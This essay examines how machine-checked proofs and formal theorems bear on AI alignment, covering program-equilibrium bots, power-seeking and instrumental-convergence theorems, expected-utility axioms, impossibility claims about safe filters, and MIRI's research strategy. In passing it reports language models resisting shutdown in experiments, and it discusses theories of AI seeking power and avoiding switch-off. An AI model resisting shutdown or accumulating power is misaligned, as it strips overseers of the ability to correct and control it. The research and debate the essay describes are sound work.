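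The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called DupocBot searches for a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. CupodBot instead searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates.

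In 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when these two programs meet. The question is hard because each program's choice depends on what the other can prove about it. Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry to answer the question.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof that CupodBot will cooperate with DupocBot into an equally long proof that DupocBot will defect against CupodBot. DupocBot searches for the first proof and CupodBot for the second, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate, which is impossible because the proof system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of *k*.

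The argument is short enough to follow without Lean, but it depends on carefully choosing definitions so that swapping the actions never makes a proof longer. Duclaux and colleagues therefore chose a proof system in which one action stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which, and they count every symbol as having length one. Critch, Dennis and Russell had not fixed a particular system. The result settles the question for one reasonable proof system, but checking the proof in Lean can't show that this system is the right one to study. Someone who prefers another would have to check whether the symmetry still holds there.

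Most of the Lean code deals with a different problem. Critch, Dennis and Russell had shown that DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself if *k* is large enough. If there is a short proof that it cooperates, DupocBot will find the proof and cooperate, so the statement that it cooperates is true. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 covers such statements. If a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Critch had extended the theorem to proofs of limited length in 2019.

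Critch's version assumed that the system can confirm a proof of length ℓ with another proof whose length is at most proportional to ℓ. For their own system, Duclaux and colleagues proved a much looser limit, which grows like ℓ¹⁶, and showed that this is enough. Their theorem replaces an assumption in Critch's argument rather than correcting a mistake in it.

The looser limit works because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with *k*. But *k* may have to be enormous. For example, if a proof had log₂ *k* symbols, the 16th power of its length would be smaller than *k* only once *k* exceeded about 3 × 10³².

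The team added 96,000 of the 159,000 lines, on five separate days, to replace that one assumption. Few people would have spent years of expert time on this, since the assumption was plausible and the conclusion did not change, but at the new prices it is affordable. Making such work affordable may be one of the more useful effects of AI provers on alignment theory, where papers often list plausible assumptions that nobody has had time to examine.

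Duclaux and colleagues also refuted a published claim about DIMCID, a program that defects if it finds a short proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They showed that for large enough *k* it defects against everyone, whereas Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" is true because its first half is false, so DIMCID can prove it and defects. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This argument holds whatever the opponent does. The result also answers another of the open questions, since DupocBot can never prove that DIMCID will cooperate and so defects against it.

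Here formal work found an error that experts had made in the alignment literature about a program that can be described in one sentence. The refutation takes only a few lines, so a careful reader could have found it on paper. Checking it in Lean removed any doubt that it was correct.

Duclaux and colleagues worked out 69 of the 78 possible pairings among 12 programs. The other nine are still open because a program has to prove that another program's search will fail, and a proof that no short proof exists may be too long to find. How long it must be depends on an unsolved problem in logic, so they proved what happens in these pairings under each possible answer. Other people have used Lean on related results, including the expected-utility theorem and an older version of this theory with no limit on proof length.

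### Whether anyone has to understand the proof

If AI can write 100,000-line proofs, people will not read them. Miranda thinks this is fine, since he wants people to check the statement and Lean to check the proof. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof is beyond most mathematicians but whose statement fits on one line. Anyone relying on the formal version has to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. He thinks this division of work matters more as AI produces arguments that experts struggle to judge. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and Miranda wrote that he did not understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics.

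The volume is also growing quickly. The Lean code for Garg's 14 papers alone is about 555,000 lines, which would take more than two years to read at 1,000 lines per working day.

Without formal proofs, it can be hard to tell which AI-generated solutions are correct. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten research questions to test AI systems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who studied the results, estimated that the systems had solved six to eight between them, but OpenAI could not tell which of its own solutions were correct. Litt found only one credible solution in Lean, and some wrong solutions came with claims that they had been formalised. David Bessis recounts this in *The fall of the theorem economy* and expects AI to do much better within a year, though he thinks it would still miss the point of mathematics.

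Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks the point of mathematics is human understanding. Theorems were a good measure of it because people could rarely prove a hard one without first inventing concepts that made it easier, but an AI can now produce the theorem without the concepts. He says proving one of his own best theorems was straightforward once he had the right definitions, and that other mathematicians have since used the definitions more than the theorem.

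Bessis's main example is a 200,000-line Lean proof, produced by the company Math Inc, of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers who maintain Lean's library had been working on the same results for years, and many of them were angry. The company's proof has no clean definitions that others can build on, so somebody would have to rewrite it before it could be added to the library, and they would get little credit for doing so. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a part that people understand and a part he calls "Mathslop", made up of results known to be correct but never understood by anyone. He concedes that the second part may still have significant value.

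In alignment, a proof that nobody understands is good enough for some purposes. A developer who wants to know whether an AI agent can change files outside its folder needs to know that the access-control code is correct, but gains little from understanding why. Miranda says that the statement and the list of assumptions are what matter. Users of seL4 already rely on its proof in this way, since few of them can have read its 200,000 lines.

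Bessis's argument is stronger when researchers are still working out what they mean. The proof of the off-switch theorem is useful partly because readers can follow it and immediately guess that the result will weaken if the human makes mistakes. An unreadable proof would have established the same theorem but would not have led readers to that guess.

Researchers can test whether a theorem needs an assumption by deleting it and asking the AI to prove the theorem again or find a counterexample. A new proof shows that the assumption was unnecessary, and a counterexample shows that the theorem fails without it. If the AI finds neither, the researchers have learned little. Each attempt is now cheap enough to make this practical, although someone still has to decide which assumptions are worth deleting.

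Miranda's division of labour also works less well for alignment than for his example, Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers, addition and powers that everybody defines in the same way. A theorem about corrigibility might also fit on one line, but that line would refer to an agent, a shutdown command and a human's wishes, each of which would need its own definition. Miranda accepts that people must understand the formalisation and cannot just skim it. For the game between DupocBot and CupodBot, that includes understanding the choice of proof system, because the answer depends on it. For corrigibility, it means choosing between existing definitions that conflict, which doesn't get easier when proofs take less work to produce.

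## Judging what a theorem says about real AI systems

A theorem can be correct, faithfully translated into Lean and based on definitions that everyone accepts, yet have little to do with the AI systems people build. This risk is greatest when the conclusion sounds dramatic. The mathematics does not establish that intelligent agents seek power, that rational agents must maximise something, or that nobody can make AI safe, although published theorems seem to show each of these.

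### Why most goals favour keeping options open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that survival and acquiring resources are convergent subgoals, useful for a wide range of final goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into mathematics.

A small example shows how their reasoning works. An agent has two possible first moves. One switches it off permanently. The other takes it to a hub, from which it can go to any of three other end states and stay there. Every state has a reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the reward for passing through the hub does not matter. The best policy is to go to whichever end state has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, and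 three of them lie beyond the hub, so

P(the hub is the best first move) = 3/4.

With 999 end states beyond the hub, the probability would be 99.9%.

When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they are counting the ways to reorder rewards among outcomes, so their theorems do not need random rewards. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, such as 8, 5, 2 and 1, to the four end states. The 8 falls on being switched off in six of them, and the hub is the best first move in the other 18. Their general result is that when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of a smaller set, at least as many reorderings favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

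They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V**(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the present, which the agent cannot change. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. The hub has a power of 3/4, because that is the average of the highest of three such rewards.

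Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and gaining it need not harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources in ways that harm others, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

### From optimal policies to trained networks

The theorems describe optimal policies, which trained networks rarely find in complex environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that the theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can see in full. A forum critic added that the theorems do not apply in states where the agent can undo its action.

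Another researcher argued with Turner online that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, because in anything like the real world they would be impossibly complex and more like a cheat sheet than a skill. The researcher also argued that people can be confident DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar will not take over the world, although they know almost nothing about optimal StarCraft play. Turner replied that theorists should understand the simple case first and then ask which differences matter. He later wrote that he had been wrong to disagree, and that the error had made his work much less useful.

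In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They require only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing one of its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. One of their example procedures takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other redirects the procedure from A to B, so five of the six settings lead to B. A procedure that chooses A regardless of the number is not retargetable.

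The new condition covers agents that plan imperfectly, agents that settle for a good enough result and, under further assumptions, agents trained by reinforcement learning. It is so weak that even an agent that picks its end state at random meets it. In the hub example, such an agent avoids being switched off three-quarters of the time, although it has no goal. The result therefore depends less on intelligence than on how many settings lead to each outcome. For a trained network, the settings include the reward function and the training data. Developers choose these deliberately, so what happens under most settings may not happen in most of the systems they build.

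Turner now thinks the original paper also made the deeper mistake of treating reward as the trained agent's goal. In his post *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward mainly changes the network by strengthening whatever computations came before it. If an AI could give itself reward by seizing a button, but training has never reinforced thoughts about doing so, Turner sees no reason to expect it to seize the button. Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward, but he compares that to a guarantee that a person's own learning could force them to become a drug addict.

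Turner still likes the first paper within its scope, and thinks the second could apply to realistic agents. He currently thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan towards their own goals. Whether they are informative about a trained network then depends on whether training produces such planning and towards which goals, and neither paper settles this.

### Counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting reward functions does little to predict what an agent will do, because an agent acts on its own values, not on reorderings of them. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping her comes out best in only six of the 24 reorderings, as being switched off did in the hub example. This doesn't mean the person narrowly avoided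 becoming a criminal, because upbringing and learning do not assign values at random.

The count also depends on how someone models the environment. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is true and developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, which implies that counting states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

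A defender could reply that the states open to a running AI differ from each other, unlike the rooms of Dreamland. This reply is plausible, but it relies on knowing something about what the agent cares about. The original argument was attractive because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

Thorstad also separates the claim that power would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it regardless of the consequences. Most people would benefit from more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things. Anyone arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the theorems on avoiding shutdown mostly support a later step in the argument, that an AI already trying to disempower people would resist being switched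 off.

Thorstad's argument that training will produce reasonable values is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but not that it would act on it. In the shutdown experiments on 13 language models, some resisted shutdown, and the theorems do not explain why an instruction to allow it worked far better on some models than on others.

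In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent has random desires. He finds that such an agent is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires, and that give it more choices later.

The first of these biases is the least obvious. Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B or a coin toss between C and D, and its values for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The coin toss is worth the average of two values, which is less often extreme than a single value, so it is the best choice only 30% of the time, compared with 35% each for A and B.

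Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only lose time by acquiring resources first. He concludes that instrumental reasoning at best weakly supports Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

One commenter objected that Gallow compares individual plans when he should compare kinds of plan. Suppose there are ten plans and nine begin with acquiring resources. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but 90% of the time the best of all ten begins with acquiring resources. Another commenter doubted that desires for different worlds would be independent, since an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly.

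Discussing an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asked critics of his probability distribution which one they would use instead. He agreed that more plans begin with moves that keep options open, but pointed out that these moves also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be stronger in a given decision. Nobody seems to have data on how likely training is to produce different goals, and without it neither side can turn its calculation into a forecast.

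### Whether rational agents must maximise something

All these arguments are easier to make about an agent that maximises a single quantity. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists coherence arguments among the reasons people give for expecting advanced AI to be such an agent. The idea is that an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function will waste resources, so it has a reason to become more consistent.

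People often cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. The theorem has four axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* is at least as good as *r*, then *p* is at least as good as *r* |
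| Continuity | If *p* is better than *q* and *q* is better than *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* is better than *q*, and another is worse than *q* |
| Independence | If *p* is better than *q*, it stays better when the agent mixes both with the same share of any third lottery |

An agent satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that, for any two lotteries,

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*).

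Each sum is a lottery's expected utility. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Suppose a car has utility 1, getting nothing has utility 0, and an agent is indifferent between a bicycle and a 30% chance of the car. The bicycle then has utility 0.3, and the agent must prefer a 40% chance of the car to the bicycle.

Waste and exploitation do not appear in the theorem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or choose strategies that are worse than others available to it. People instead offer "money pump" arguments, which try to show that breaking an axiom lets someone drain the agent's money. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. These arguments need extra premises, and Thornley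 thinks they fail to support the completeness axiom.

Suppose A is a job as a pilot, A-minus is the same job with £1,000 less pay, and B is a job as a violinist. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of the others. This lack of preference is not indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B, and between B and A-minus, would also have to be indifferent between A and A-minus.

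In the money pump, an agent that has A swaps it for B, since it does not prefer A, and then swaps B for A-minus, since it does not prefer B. This leaves it with what it started with, less £1,000. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it may keep B but must refuse A-minus. It can follow this rule without deciding whether it prefers A or B.

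One reply is that the rule makes the agent behave more and more as if its preferences were complete. After turning down A, it treats B as better than A-minus. After it has rejected enough options, little of the original gap in its preferences may be left.

Wentworth and David Lorell reply differently, modeling the agent as a committee in which every member can veto a change. Suppose the committee has two members and will get one offer, equally likely to be either of two swaps. The first swap is worth +3 to one member and −1 to the other, and the second is worth −1 and +3. Whichever swap is offered, the member who would lose vetoes it, so the committee gains nothing. If the members agree in advance to accept either swap, each expects to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The agent therefore has a reason to fill in its missing preferences.

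The committee's calculation is sound, but it requires that the agent can foresee the offers and commit itself. It shows that some agents with incomplete preferences would benefit from completing them, but not that every such agent will. This matters for design because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer. An agent with no preference between an early and a late shutdown would not give anything up to change when it is shut down.

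The theorem's conclusion is also nearly empty if an outcome is defined as an entire history of the world, because any behaviour then maximises some utility function. Even a robot that twitches at random maximises a function that gives 1 to the exact history it produces and 0 to all others. To predict anything, people have to assume that the agent cares about something narrower, such as money or the number of paperclips, and the theorem provides no reason for that assumption.

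### A machine-checked proof of the expected-utility theorem

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) proves the theorem in Lean and presents the result as a rigorous foundation for applications including AI alignment. Li calls completeness an idealisation, because people sometimes find options hard to compare, but adopts it as a useful simplification. Lean can check what follows from completeness but not whether any AI system has complete preferences.

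The Lean version also has a more basic problem, which is that its continuity axiom applies even when *q* is the same lottery as *p*. The usual axiom applies only when *p* is better than *q* and *q* is better than *r*. In Li's paper, both the mathematical text and the Lean code require only that *p* be at least as good as *q*, *q* at least as good as *r*, and *p* better than *r*.

Suppose an agent prefers £10 to nothing. Let *p* and *q* both be £10 for certain, and let *r* be nothing. The printed continuity axiom requires some gamble between £10 and nothing to be better than £10 for certain. The independence axiom requires every such gamble to be worse, because it replaces part of a sure £10 with a chance of nothing. No agent with this preference can satisfy both axioms. The same argument applies to any preference, so the only agents that satisfy the printed axioms are indifferent between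 everything. For those agents the theorem is true but trivial, because any constant utility function represents their preferences.

The original theorem is unaffected, and the axiom is easy to repair by requiring strict preferences in both places. Li credits the formalisation with clarifying the theorem's boundary conditions, but the fault is in one of those conditions, the case where *q* equals *p*. Lean accepted the proof because a proof from axioms that hardly anything satisfies is still valid. This is a published case of the problem shown by the earlier hypothetical example, the off-switch theorem with natural numbers.

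Reviewers can guard against it by asking for a nontrivial example that satisfies all the assumptions. Here, the example could be an agent that prefers £10 to nothing, with a proof in Lean that it meets the axioms. The proof would fail immediately with the original axioms but succeed with the repaired one. Reviewers could then ask whether real AI systems have preferences of this kind.

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

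Impossibility theorems need the same scrutiny, because a true theorem about a very strong guarantee can seem to rule out every safety method. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) presents five results and concludes that making AI safe through machine learning is logically impossible.

Yao proves that checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every system. Yao counts a system as safe only if someone proves it harmless on every possible input, and assumes that the type of network being checked can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs. As with Agarwal's similar result, developers can still choose a network that is easy to check, such as the tank controller.

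Another result, from Yao, is that safe policies have measure zero, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. This is less worrying than it sounds, as a finite example shows. Suppose a system can either comply with or refuse each of 100 possible requests, and only refusing is safe. Then only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible policies is safe. Someone choosing at random would almost certainly miss it, but a programmer could write it in one line. Whether training finds a safe policy depends on how it searches, so the share of policies that are safe does not settle the question. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions applies here too, although Yao's count is used to argue for pessimism about finding any safe system, not to predict power-seeking.

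Yao claims that the results also hold when a system may make occasional errors. Whether a theorem covers such systems depends on which definition it uses, because the paper gives ε two meanings. As alignment error, ε is the share of inputs on which the system acts unsafely, so a small ε allows a few failures. In the definition of ε-robust safety, ε is how far someone may alter an input. As printed, that definition requires safe behaviour on every input, whatever the value of ε.

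When some errors are acceptable, developers can test instead of proving, however complicated the network is. Yao argues that society will tolerate less and less error as AI becomes more capable, and testing does become impractical for very rare failures. The tests must also resemble the situations in which people will use the system. These difficulties are serious, but they don't make testing logically impossible.

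Yao's central argument, the Enumeration Paradox, does not use these theorems. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules, but according to Yao, teaching a rule requires examples that only someone with the complete rule could provide. That requirement is doubtful, because people can label photographs of dogs without being able to define a dog, and networks learn from the labels. The networks may still fail on unusual cases, so the argument is a good reason to expect errors, but it does not show that safety is impossible.

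Yao ends with a choice between limiting AI capabilities, accepting some risk that nobody can rule out, and finding new approaches to safety. Engineers already do the first two with most dangerous machines. A Lean check of the core theorems was in progress when the paper appeared in June 2025, but even a successful check would not justify the assumption that a system must be safe on every input.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some harmful prompts will get past any filter. Vassilev defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking forbidden ones. Under the theorem, for any program that checks proofs about forbidden prompts, there is a truth it can never verify.

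The unverifiable truth, however, is about the length of computer programs, not harm. It has the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n* bits", and a filter does not need to prove statements of that form. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a proof system cannot prove them once *n* is large enough, even though many are true.

Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". A very short program can block exactly those prompts, so a system that uses it is perfectly aligned with the policy by Vassilev's definition. Infinitely many prompts contain the word, and for some of them the checker can never prove that no short program prints them. Vassilev's theorem is therefore true of this system, even though no forbidden prompt gets through. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every policy, even if it uses a silly policy like this.

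Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which limit the length of prompts. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify this false statement as support for the theorem, although the theorem requires a true statement that cannot be verified. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, a filter could in principle hold a complete list of the forbidden ones. The list would be far too long to store, but that limit is practical and unrelated to incompleteness.

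Filters do fail in practice, and Vassilev cites tests in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. These tests are much better evidence than the theorem. They also support Vassilev's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the filter.

### An audit list

Readers can check a correct theorem's relevance in five steps.

1. **Object.** Write down what the theorem describes, such as an optimal policy, a reward function, a training algorithm or a proof checker. Then write down what people want to know about. If the two differ, look for the argument that connects them. A theorem about rewards, for example, needs a further claim about how training turns rewards into goals.

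2. **Quantifiers.** Restate the conclusion with every "all", "most" and "some" in place, and say what they range over. "No method is fast at checking every network" does not imply "nobody can check this network". "Most reorderings of a reward function" does not mean "most systems that developers will train".

3. **Idealisations.** List what the model leaves out or makes perfect, and find out whether the conclusion survives without each idealisation. The theorem on reward hacking, for instance, depends on letting the robot mix its policies at random. Also ask for a non-trivial example that satisfies all the assumptions at once.

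4. **Evidence for each assumption.** Work out what observation would count against it, since the conclusion is only as secure as its least certain assumption. To test completeness, researchers could offer an AI agent a choice between two very different options many times, then improve one of them slightly. An indifferent agent should switch to the improved option every time, while an agent with no preference might not. To test claims about typical goals, they could train the same design many times from different starting points and count how many of the resulting agents avoid shutdown.

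5. **Effect of small violations.** Change one assumption slightly and calculate the result again. The table does this for the hub example, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Change to the example | Probability that the hub is the best first move |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| The agent discounts future rewards, with γ = 0.9 | 0.725 |
| 10% of the time, the hub sends the agent to one of its three end states at random | 0.725 |
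| Two of the three end states beyond the hub always have the same reward | 0.67 |
| All three always have the same reward | 0.5 |
| The agent can choose between three ways of being switched off, each with its own reward | 0.5 |
| Developers always give being switched off the highest reward | 0 |

The result barely changes if the agent is slightly impatient or has slightly less control. It depends much more on how the modeller divides the world into states, and it no longer applies if developers can reliably choose the agent's goal. Someone who wants to apply the theorem to a real AI system should therefore first find out which goals its training produces.

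## Dividing research effort between theorems and other work

Proving a theorem takes time and money that could go to other work, even when the theorem applies to real AI systems. The right share for theorems depends on whether a researcher, a group or a funder is deciding. A researcher has one set of skills and perhaps a few years. A group can employ some people who prove things and others who train models. A funder can back several approaches whose assumptions contradict each other, expecting most of them to fail. MIRI has spent the longest working on theorems, so its record is the main evidence about how that choice turns out.

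### MIRI's bet on agent foundations

In 2013 MIRI made agent foundations its main focus, under the name "highly reliable agent design". It wanted an exact account of how an ideal AI system would reason and decide. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) describe this as one of the most ambitious and controversial approaches to AI safety.

One problem was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI's best-known answer, logical induction, treats each statement as a share that will pay 1 if the statement turns out to be true, and uses the share's price as the probability. The prices must not let any trader with limited computing time and limited risk make unlimited profits. Suppose each share pays out if a particular digit of π is 7, and the digits are too distant for any trader to calculate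 in time. If the shares always cost 0.3 but only a tenth of them pay out, a trader can sell them and gain 0.2 each on average, so the prices have to fall towards 0.1.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, reviewed five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best recent work. Four technical advisers took part, including Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper about the proof assistant HOL, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the work was especially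 unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The review was limited because Open Philanthropy had asked for papers by newer staff and logical induction was too recent for outside reviewers to see. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the reviews could not be used to distinguish good work from bad. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) nevertheless called them a very valuable record of how experts had responded.

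Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, having considered $1.5 million a year for two years. It thought it might be wrong about the research, and few other funders would support it. It also credited MIRI with setting out the alignment problem in detail before almost anyone else. Open Philanthropy later increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had first turned down. The main reason was that one outstanding machine-learning researcher had praised logical induction. Most of the advisers were still sceptical, but so few people can judge the field that one reader's opinion can change a large part of its funding.

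### Turning doubts into a budget

Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda for that review and explained his own doubts in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he could not find any complete theory of this kind that had helped someone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. Few AI researchers supported the work, although some had taken up other MIRI topics, such as corrigibility. Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

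Dewey estimated that a mature version of MIRI's theory had a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance if they did a reasonable amount. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance although few philosophers had taken it up, so even he did not treat a lack of supporters as decisive.

Soares replied that MIRI did not expect anyone to prove an AI system literally safe, but wanted to prevent early design mistakes that are hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, whose designers decided in the 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, a decision that still causes security flaws.

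Dewey still wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size, partly because hardly anyone else would do the work. A commenter on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quoted a related argument by Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher. Krakovna thought a line of research is worth supporting if it covers reasonable assumptions that other groups are not exploring.

A simple model shows how Dewey's 10% estimate could become a share of a budget. Suppose theory has a 10% chance of being what people need, experimental work has a 70% chance, and each doubling of the money spent on the approach people need adds the same value. The best plan then divides the money in proportion to the chances, so theory gets 10/80, or 12.5%. If returns didn't diminish, the best plan would be to spend it all on experiments. Dewey's estimate therefore supports a modest share for theory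 only if returns diminish, which they probably do when there are few qualified people to hire.

### Why MIRI changed course

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a second programme that involved much more engineering. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the programme sought new foundations for optimisation and ways to make parts of an AI's thinking transparent. Soares wrote in the same update that this second programme had "largely failed". His judgement did not cover MIRI's work on agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale.

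In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, chief executive Malo Bourgon explained that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and after the release of ChatGPT it found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it had expected. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. One staff member disagreed with the change in priorities, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with agent foundations could help people write safety standards.

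MIRI then closed its agent-foundations team, as Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still considered the team a clear success for its time because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This is an insider's opinion about the team's influence on other researchers. Neither MIRI's defenders nor its reviewers name a deployed AI system that one of the team's theorems made safer.

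MIRI said it made this decision because it had too little time, not because it had found the mathematics to be wrong or useless. The decision is strong evidence against theoretical programmes that need decades, but weaker evidence against small theorems that people could use within a year.

### Two views of the field's priorities

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated in 2023 that only about 300 researchers were in the field, compared with perhaps 100,000 in machine learning. He also thought the field was badly directed, with many of its researchers doing theory that had little connection to real models. He was sceptical of both ARC's heuristic arguments and MIRI's decision theory. Deep learning had advanced through experiments, often with crude tricks, and he expected alignment to advance the same way.

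He wanted researchers to keep thinking abstractly, but to use that thinking to choose methods that might still work on superhuman systems, and then to test those methods on current models. His example was a way to detect whether a language model is honest without relying on people to label its answers.

Aschenbrenner's own view of the problem weakens his comparison with deep learning. Experiments improved deep learning quickly because researchers could see whether a model had got better. But he also argued that people will not be able to judge the outputs of superhuman systems reliably. If so, researchers cannot simply keep whichever trick works. They need some other reason to trust a method, which the debate theorems are meant to provide.

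David Manheim, who wrote *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* with Issa Rice, defended mathematical safety research the same year. He thought it was too early to conclude that there was too little time for it. Many problems that machine-learning researchers now study first came up in theoretical work years earlier. Policy might also delay the most dangerous systems, and methods that align the first AGI may not work on much more capable successors.

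Manheim argued that moving money from mathematics to language-model safety would help only if language-model safety were short of money, and he thought it was not. Moving people would help only if mathematicians were equally good at machine learning, which many are not. One commenter added that mathematics is very cheap because it needs no large computers. Manheim also thought the mathematics was unlikely to make AI more powerful, but another commenter was less sure, because a theory of how agents plan might help someone build a better planner.

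Aschenbrenner and Manheim could both be right about what the next person to join the field should do, since the answer may depend on that person's skills. A strong machine-learning researcher should probably run experiments, while a logician may contribute more by proving theorems than by becoming a mediocre engineer.

### Short timelines and cheap proofs

Suppose that alignment research is useful only if it is finished before AGI arrives, and that the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year until it does. If there is an even chance of AGI within nine years, a ten-year project has a 46% chance of finishing in time, and a two-year project has an 86% chance. The ten-year project is then the better choice if its result would be about twice as valuable as the two-year project's. If there is an even chance of AGI within three years, the chances of finishing in time fall to 10% and 63%, and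 the ten-year project's result would have to be more than six times as valuable.

AI can also shorten the programme. If it cut the ten years to four, the chance of finishing in time in the three-year case would rise from 10% to 40%, and the result would need to be only 1.6 times as valuable as the two-year project's. But although AI has already made proofs much easier to produce, it is less likely to speed up the other parts of the work. This makes skill at long proofs less valuable and skill at asking precise questions more valuable.

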